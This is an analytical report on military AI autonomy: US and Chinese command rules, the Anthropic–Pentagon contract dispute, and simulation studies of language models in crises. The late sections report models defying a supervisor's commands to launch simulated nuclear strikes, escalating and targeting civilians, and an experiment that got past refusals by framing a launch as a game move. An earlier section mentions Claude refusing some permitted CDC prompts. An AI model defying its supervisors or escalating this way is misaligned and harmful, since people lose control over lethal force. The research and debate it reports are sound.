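In June 2026, however, a Defense Department official gave the American news outlet NOTUS a statement that cited the directive and said "a human operator has always been in the loop" where the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

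If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the statement is wrong about the directive and hard to reconcile with weapons already in service. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect incoming missiles and fire at them by itself, which puts its crew on the loop. The official may have meant more loosely that a person always decides to use the weapon and answers for what happens, which would also be true of a minefield. The next sentence of the statement supports this reading, since it places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command rather than the software.

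The statement may still describe how the United States operates most of its weapons today. Just Security infers from the directive that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It adds that no reports contradict this, but that the department has never said so directly. The directive is weak evidence for this because it sets out the approval process but does not record which weapons have been approved.

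Officials have said that the United States may be compelled to build such weapons if its competitors do, and it is not clear whether any of them already has. Ukrainian intelligence described the Russian V2U drone as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

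### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum ties the update to the rapid progress of AI and to respect for the chain of command. It separately requires that no vendor be able to switch off or alter the military's AI.

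The memorandum gives little idea of what should happen to the standard. It criticises America's competitors for "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but never uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. A new directive that relied on this definition alone would require less than the present one, because a person can monitor and correct a weapon without having judged the attack beforehand.

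The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new text had been published by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one. The policy may still have changed, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and the law requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees, not the public, about changes to the directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of rewriting the policy in a "compressed" time, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A veteran of Pentagon policy debates told Breaking Defense that the 90-day deadline was long enough if the changes were modest. Another expert quoted by Breaking Defense saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum as a whole.

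Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially concerned about an update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. His point is fair for malfunctions, but it is less reassuring about a drone that works perfectly and leaves its operator nothing to judge. Horowitz also thought Congress should put the human role in the use of force into law.

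The department is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November calls for the department to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to start work by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

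### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

The directive requires tests of any AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS is too sweeping when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The gap is in software outside a weapon. If a missile launcher's own computer ranks targets, the directive applies to it. If the same program runs on a server at headquarters and sends its list to a dozen launchers, the department could say that it is not a weapon system and is therefore excluded. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary, so its own text does not settle whether the program is one.

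Bondar and Mande want the update to close this gap. They start from the directive's test, which is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The test isn't limited to drones and munitions, but they argue that people apply it to the drone out of habit, while the important choices are moving into software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and allocates weapons. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and depends on a program called Delta to coordinate them. The Pentagon gave a similar role to Maven Smart System in March 2026. People still make the decision to strike in both systems, but CSIS expects such software to select and engage targets without an operator soon.

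Bondar and Mande's proposed definition would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is built into a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They want the United States to adopt autonomy faster and to begin experiments now, so that the military learns before a war how such software fails.

Just Security argues for a more limited change, in which the department would keep the directive's structure and clarify the definitions, beginning with "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, or who would be responsible if it attacked something else.

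A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can be anywhere within ten kilometres, so the drones would have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Unless they can recognise the individual vehicles, they will in practice attack any tank they find there. The directive expressly says that a type of target is not a specific target group, so a swarm that did so would have become an autonomous weapon mid-flight, without a software change or a senior review. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its users intended to stop or ask an operator. With better definitions, engineers would know whether scattered tanks should trigger that rule.

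The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest. Just Security also wants the update to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and it accepts that a weapon may become one part of a connected network. The proposals disagree mainly over whether to extend the definition to the network or explain how the existing categories apply to it.

Bondar and Mande have the better argument about software that sends a target straight to a weapon. Such software makes the choice the directive was written to govern, and running it on a server instead of the drone should not exempt it. But they also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their own definition and could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Under that reading, commanders would have to submit a great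 deal of software to the same few senior officials, and resubmit it whenever an update substantially changed the algorithms.

The narrower definition also has a drawback. It would exclude the program that drew the lieutenant's red box, because she pressed "approve" before the munition struck. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as it stood in June, would cover such software by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS notes that the draft did not describe what that judgment would look like.

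## Whom a military AI should obey

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, but not the people whose orders the weapon should accept once it is deployed. China's working papers and the campaigners' definitions also leave this out. Chinese and American law do specify whom soldiers must obey, and engineers can start from those rules, though applying them to software is mostly inference.

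### The Party, its chairman and the commissars

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party. The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, places them under the Party's leadership and requires soldiers to be loyal to the motherland and the Party. Recruits swear to obey the Party's leadership before they swear to obey orders.

Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the final say. Article 93 of China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, and in 2017 the Party added this "chairman responsibility system" to its charter.

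At lower levels, a commander and a political commissar share command of most units. The commander runs operations and training, while the commissar runs personnel, discipline and ideology. Both answer to the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. In an emergency, the commander and commissar may act at once and report afterwards.

A military AI built on these rules would rank the chairman above everyone and treat a commander's authority as delegated by the Party. It would also need to identify which decisions a commander may make alone. This is all inference, since the public record contains no PLA rule on whether a commissar must approve an order to a weapon.

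Loyalty to a party could mean two different things in software. In the simpler version, the armed patrol boat from the earlier examples accepts only orders signed with a digital key issued by the commission. Changing the boat's mission might require two keys, the commander's and the commissar's, and engineers can test both rules.

The other version is a model trained to favour the Party's interests and to judge orders by them. This would be much harder to test, and the Party might not like the result, because a model that can judge whether an order serves the Party can also conclude that an order from the Party's own leaders does not. Leaders who worry about disloyal generals have little reason to want a model with political opinions, even if they approved those opinions.

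### What the purges change

China's leaders worry about disloyal generals. The Central Military Commission formed in 2022 had seven members. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political work. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. *PLA Daily* accused both of trampling on the chairman responsibility system. The only remaining members were Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline.

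The purges left formal authority with the chairman but removed most of the people who would turn his wishes into orders. They reached political as well as operational officers, so a commissar's signature does not guarantee that an order is loyal.

Software would have difficulty keeping up with changes in who holds authority. A dismissed vice-chairman's key has to stop working by the next day on every vessel, including those keeping radio silence. Whoever maintains the list of valid keys would hold more practical power than most generals, and the Party would presumably want to watch that office very closely.

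### A chain of command with a lawful objective

American doctrine comes closer to an explicit answer. In the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered Directive 3000.09 rewritten, President Trump defined the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". By statute, the chain runs from the president to the defense secretary to the combatant commanders.

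The memorandum applies "lawful" to the objective but doesn't specify who decides whether an objective is lawful, or require a machine to check. It does hold commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that this puts accountability inside the chain of command rather than with an outside regulator.

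The memorandum more firmly excludes companies from the chain of command. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without federal knowledge and approval. Under The Next Web's interpretation in *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

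### An answerable person, but no superior

Meaningful human control names no superior at all. Its supporters wrote it for every kind of state, so they could hardly specify a president or a party. They ask instead for an identifiable person who understands the weapon, starts the attack deliberately and is answerable under law for the result. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is a version of this.)

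This standard works better for deciding who may give an order than for ranking the people who meet it. It would exclude an admiral who outranks everyone aboard but doesn't know how the boat picks its targets. It gives no basis for choosing between two officers who both understand the boat.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three answers to the patrol boat. "Stated" means that a published rule or definition covers the point, though usually one written for people rather than machines.

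| Case | China | United States | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlawful order | Obey, since no published rule tells soldiers to refuse (inferred) | Troops must refuse a clearly illegal order (stated); whether the boat must is open | A person must judge the attack and answer for it (stated); the boat need not refuse (inferred) |
| Two conflicting orders | The higher officer's order prevails (stated); a split between commander and commissar goes to the Party committee (inferred) | The senior officer's lawful order prevails (inferred) | No answer |
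| A commander cut off or killed | A deputy takes over under the Party committee (inferred) | The next designated officer takes over (stated) | The successor must first understand the weapon and the mission (inferred) |
| A faction seizes command | Obey the chairman (inferred) | Reject anyone not properly designated (inferred) | An informed usurper might qualify (inferred) |

Suppose the boat has sunk an enemy warship and is then ordered to fire on the survivors in the water. Sinking the warship was a lawful objective, but killing shipwrecked sailors is a war crime. The wording of NSPM-11 might suggest checking only the objective, and a program that did only this could treat the second attack as part of the first.

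Software can compare ranks, but rank alone may not settle conflicting orders well. Under the PLA's 2018 internal affairs regulations, a soldier who gets an order from above his direct superior must carry it out and inform that superior. But suppose the fleet commander orders a boat to attack, and within the next hour its operator sees a hospital ship nearby and orders it to wait. Under a rule based on rank alone, the boat would follow the older, less informed order. Most navies would probably prefer it to hold fire and report the conflict.

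American doctrine has the clearest rule for who takes over when a commander dies. But an officer who inherits forty vessels in the middle of a battle may not know what any of them is targeting, and meaningful human control would keep the vessels from attacking until the officer knows. China has a particular problem at the top of its chain of command, because Xi has no publicly designated successor as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

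The **faction** is the hardest case for all of them. A boat can check only credentials, so if plotters capture the headquarters and its keys, their orders look genuine. No sensor can detect whether someone is "properly designated". China's shared command offers some protection, since plotters would need the commissar's key as well as the commander's, but not when both sides claim to be the Party. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng and Marshal Ye Jianying used the leadership's own guards to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies, all of them senior Party leaders. The Party endorsed the arrests afterwards, so a machine built to obey the Party would have had to predict the outcome that night to determine whose orders to follow.

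### The soldier's duty to refuse

According to the Red Cross's 2005 summary of customary law, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. The conference that negotiated Additional Protocol I discussed an article imposing this duty but failed to adopt one.

American military law punishes soldiers for disobeying an order only if the order was lawful. It presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one takes a risk, but the presumption does not cover a plainly criminal order. The Pentagon's law of war manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of one troops must refuse. Obedience is also no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had been following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder.

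China accepts the same customary law, and its criminal code punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in wartime. The code also punishes wartime disobedience that harms operations, with a maximum penalty of death. The 2018 regulations let a subordinate suggest changes to an order but require him to carry it out if his superior does not change it. China's law on civil servants makes officials liable for carrying out obviously unlawful orders, but the published rules for soldiers appear to have no equally clear clause.

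In the best-known Chinese refusal of orders, Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, would not lead it into Beijing to enforce martial law in May 1989. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and another officer led his army into the city.

Meaningful human control depends on a duty to refuse, though it does not create one. An operator who fully understands an attack but has no right to refuse it is not in control of it.

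### Whether a machine should ever refuse

The argument for building refusal into military AI is that large crimes have always needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of the Moscow coup, and the coup collapsed. If obedient machines replace such troops, a government or faction needs only the few people who control the machines. Machines that refuse orders would restore some of the check that troops provided. They would also refuse when a frightened, exhausted conscript might not.

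One argument against letting a military AI refuse unlawful orders is that it often lacks the facts needed to judge whether an attack is lawful, such as what intelligence officers know about a building. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could stage it, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Another objection is that whoever writes the conditions for refusal gains a veto over orders without holding any command. And a program cannot answer to a court for refusing, as a soldier can.

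These objections are strong against a machine that judges the legality of every order, but much weaker against one that refuses only a short list of acts no lawful order could require, such as firing on people it has already classified as shipwrecked. The government would write the list, and the machine would only hold fire and tell a human why. It would still make mistakes, but wrongly holding fire is usually easier to correct than wrongly firing. The main exception is defence against incoming missiles, where a ship that holds fire can be sunk. No such list would stop a coup, because orders to guard a road or jam a broadcaster look ordinary.

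### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon disputed whether the maker of a military AI may set such conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

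In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

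On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government's lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department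 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that Anthropic leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

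### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, the district court in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged there. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage procurement during a war. The two courts' final rulings also reached opposite results.

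| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, two to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term, not on speech |

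Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had backed away from its main technical claim. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but concluded that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic.

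In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit based its decision on a broad reading of "manipulate". According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may have no kill switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using models that stay "trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. On free speech, however, the two courts disagree about why the government acted.

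Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deliberate, deceptive subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, points out in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under the majority's definition an openly stated licence term can make a supplier a security risk. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different threat.

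Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

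### Whether a maker may limit use

The Pentagon's case is based on who is accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general, but neither can do much about a software company's terms of service. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. That is a serious defect if an officer needs an answer in minutes. With a dozen such suppliers, each with its own exceptions, nobody in the chain of command would know what the force could do.

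Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that its restrictions described what its product could safely do, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum load. The analogy fits the restriction on autonomous warfare fairly well, since the Pentagon can test whether the model is safe for that use and a better model could make the restriction unnecessary, but it fits the restriction on surveillance less well. Anthropic also called the limits essential to its founding purpose and values, and testing cannot settle whether the military should share those.

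How an AI's maker imposes a limit matters more to the chain of command than why. The government can see a contract term before deploying the system, and can reject it and buy elsewhere. A remote switch would let a company intervene during a battle, so NSPM-11 is right to rule one out, but the undisputed evidence is that Anthropic had none. Training is an awkward case between the two, because a model can arrive with refusals that nobody in the military chose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

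The Pentagon can test a new model for such refusals and keep the old one if it finds any unacceptable. The D.C. Circuit's majority was right that the disadvantage of keeping the old model grows as it ages. That is a reason to have several suppliers and test thoroughly, but it does not show that a company which states its limits openly and offers to leave has taken command of anything.

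## When a military AI may act without an order

A rule about whose orders to follow doesn't help a military AI when no orders are arriving. The armed patrol boat from the earlier examples may have seconds to deal with a missile, or may lose its radio link halfway through a patrol. What it does then depends on pre-delegation, permission given in advance to use force under stated conditions. A military AI that acts without an order therefore usually has human permission, but that permission may be hours old, and whoever gave it may not have foreseen the situation.

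Four such acts need separate rules. The boat may fire to defend itself or another vessel. It may attack a type of target that its commander approved before it sailed. It may continue its mission after communications fail. It may also stop an attack that a human has already approved.

### Firing in defence

American policy is most permissive when weapons defend staffed bases or crewed ships against fast or massed attacks. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons used this way from the senior review. The exemption also covers networked defence, in which a launcher somewhere else fires to protect the base.

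The exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser, because it doesn't require a fast or massed attack. If a reconnaissance drone slowly approaches the patrol boat, the boat's gun could qualify for this exemption even if it shoots the drone by itself, although no sailor is in danger and an officer has ten minutes to decide. The exemption removes only the review, so the rules of engagement have to keep the boat from starting a fight over a machine.

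Supporters of meaningful human control can accept a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without an order, if the crew switches it on briefly and over empty sea. Letting a slow drone attack without an order is harder to justify, because the ICRC calls for a supervisor with time to intervene, and an officer with that much time could make the decision instead.

### Attacking a pre-approved kind of target

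A commander might tell the boat to attack any landing craft it finds in a marked area of sea before dusk. Under the American directive, that makes the boat an autonomous weapon, and the senior officials must have approved it for such use. Once they have approved it, the directive requires no separate approval for each attack. The combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, are responsible for keeping the boat within its approved use.

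Meaningful human control puts more of the limits into the order by restricting the type of target, the area and the time. The time limit matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the boat's permission runs from noon until four o'clock, and the two governments agree to a ceasefire at half past twelve. If nobody can contact the boat, it may keep attacking for three and a half hours. With a one-hour permission, it would stop 30 minutes after the ceasefire.

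Such limits depend on the software applying them as written. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that this is less certain with agents built on language models. Designers of older systems fix the points at which the software must consult a person, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold. A language-model agent can decide when to consult someone, and even if its designers write explicit rules for this, the model has to interpret them. If it is told to consult the operator when civilians may be nearby, it must judge what "nearby" means. A commander who pre-delegates to such an agent therefore also lets it interpret the permission.

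### Carrying on after communications fail

The 2012 version of the American directive had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had already selected it. The 2023 version drops that sentence. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, along with jamming and coding errors.

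The directive still implies much of the old rule. A weapon that picks new targets after losing its link is autonomous by definition, so the military can't field it under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, it must stop or request operator input. With the link down it can't request input, so it must stop. But the directive doesn't require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost its link, as long as it remains within its time, area and other limits.

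The directive seems stricter about supervised defensive weapons. By definition, their operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. Since the directive counts degraded communications as a cause of failure, a launcher far from its operator would seem to need a backup link, or to cease fire when its only link drops. This is an inference from two definitions, and commanders would have good reason to resist it, because an enemy could then stop an air-defence battery from firing by jamming its communications.

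Supporters of meaningful human control also disagree on the answer. The ICRC wants a supervisor who can switch the weapon off, so a boat without a communications link should stop. The UN draft of December 2025 would also allow a weapon that can disable itself, while the Dutch advisers accepted attacks that nobody can stop after launch. China's working paper has the strictest wording, requiring that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

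### Stopping or holding fire

People worry less about a weapon stopping an attack by itself than starting one. Humanitarian law requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and software that detects a bus entering the target area can react sooner than a distant operator. Campaigners want human control over the use of force, so they have little reason to demand human approval for a pause. They have more reason to demand it for resuming the attack, because a weapon that waits 20 minutes for the road to clear and then attacks relies on a judgment that somebody made before the bus appeared.

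Holding fire can also lead to deaths. A defensive gun that delays firing may let a missile through, and a boat that drops out of a joint attack may expose the others. The American directive allows for this in its definition of failure, which states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets". Designers therefore need to specify when a weapon may stop as well as when it may shoot.

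### Two readings of war control

No public Chinese text on war control has rules for a machine in any of these situations. The doctrine's principles support two different answers.

Chinese doctrine can be read as putting restraint first. The PLA's encyclopedia and Zhao and Zhao both leave control to the top leaders, and in the writings Kaufman and Hartnett review, forces should stay flexible enough to answer an opponent without escalating unnecessarily. A boat whose AI opens fire without an order would come close to the unauthorised fighting that General Wang expects better technology to prevent.

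The other reading puts initiative first. Kaufman and Hartnett summarise PLA authors' advice on seizing it as "rapid, violent, and possibly pre-emptive attack", and the 2020 textbook calls for early decisions in a military crisis. A force that waits for approval of every shot will struggle to follow this advice against an opponent whose weapons fire immediately. Its leaders could instead give broad permissions in advance, perhaps through the "dynamic authorisation" that *PLA Daily* recommends.

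The table infers what each reading would mean for the boat.

| Unprompted act | Restraint first | Initiative first |
|---|---|---|
| Firing in defence | Only at a weapon about to hit | Also at the ship or aircraft that launched it |
| Attacking a pre-approved kind of target | Only after leaders open the area to attack, and for a short time | From the start of fighting, using a list approved in peacetime |
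| Carrying on after communications fail | Stop and return | Finish the task, so that jamming does not win the enemy time |
| Holding fire | Allowed, with an immediate report, because leaders may want the pressure kept up | Allowed only if the delay does not lose the opportunity |

The restraint reading fits a crisis better. Initiative is valuable to leaders because it lets them choose when to act, and they lose that choice if a boat fires early. Once they have decided on war, broad permissions are easier to justify. The difficult stage is the "quasi-war" between crisis and war. Kaufman and Hartnett found that military operations in this stage appear to aim both to resolve the crisis and to prepare to win if it becomes a war. An officer can try to balance those aims as events unfold, but if software is to act, somebody would have to rank them in advance.

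A force that restrains its software in ordinary combat could still let it act freely in cyber and space warfare, which some PLA writers consider less escalatory. But an opponent that suddenly lost its early-warning satellites might see the loss as escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Permissions are fairly easy to write for a gun that reacts to an object's speed and direction. Researchers have also tested language models on much broader choices about escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden, and in rare cases nuclear use. Those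 models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and found escalation fairly easy to reduce. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. A prompt to consider de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. But Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so the less escalatory versions may have conceded too much.

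Other tests are closer to the patrol boat's situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that every model tested in a simulated command role chose some civilian targets, and did so more often as the simulation went on. This increase is an argument for letting a military AI act without an order only for short periods. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes 2025 tests of 12 models that included simulated nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Limits on pre-delegation cannot fix that kind of disobedience.

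In the most elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

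Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. The percentages below are out of the 14 times each model played a leader, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
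| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and only the affected side knew. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements, after it had chosen a lower level of nuclear escalation.

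*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models separate multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in between 8% and 23% of their answers. The lowest rate was ERNIE's and the highest was GLM's, both Chinese models. Every model chose an actual strike in less than 2% of its answers.

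Much of the difference between 95% and 2% comes from counting games in one case and decisions in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Other differences in design, including Payne's deadlines and his models' memory of earlier moves, could account for the rest.

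The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game where a nuclear launch against a defenceless opponent always won. When the sides were otherwise level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese, but not Chinese.

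### What a simulation can show about a fielded system

None of these figures is an estimate of how often a fielded system would escalate. A ship's missile-defence gun doesn't need a language model. An army that used one would add its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models refused when asked directly, so the experiment bypassed a safeguard that might operate in practice.

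The experiments also don't establish that models are worse than people, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did make the comparison, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But the experts were also playing a game, and may have acted differently than they would in a real crisis.

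Simulations are better at revealing faults that should rule a system out. Pre-delegation works only if the same conditions reliably produce the same act. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They ran the models at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably make the answers more uniform. Consistency alone isn't enough, however, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear strikes most often.

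Payne's deadline result suggests that the software should also be tested under time pressure. Many unprompted acts happen because there is no time to ask, so a trial that gives the software plenty of time may miss them. Passing even a hurried trial would be limited evidence of safety, since a real enemy will create situations that the testers did not.

### The agreement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all but Israel and North Korea.

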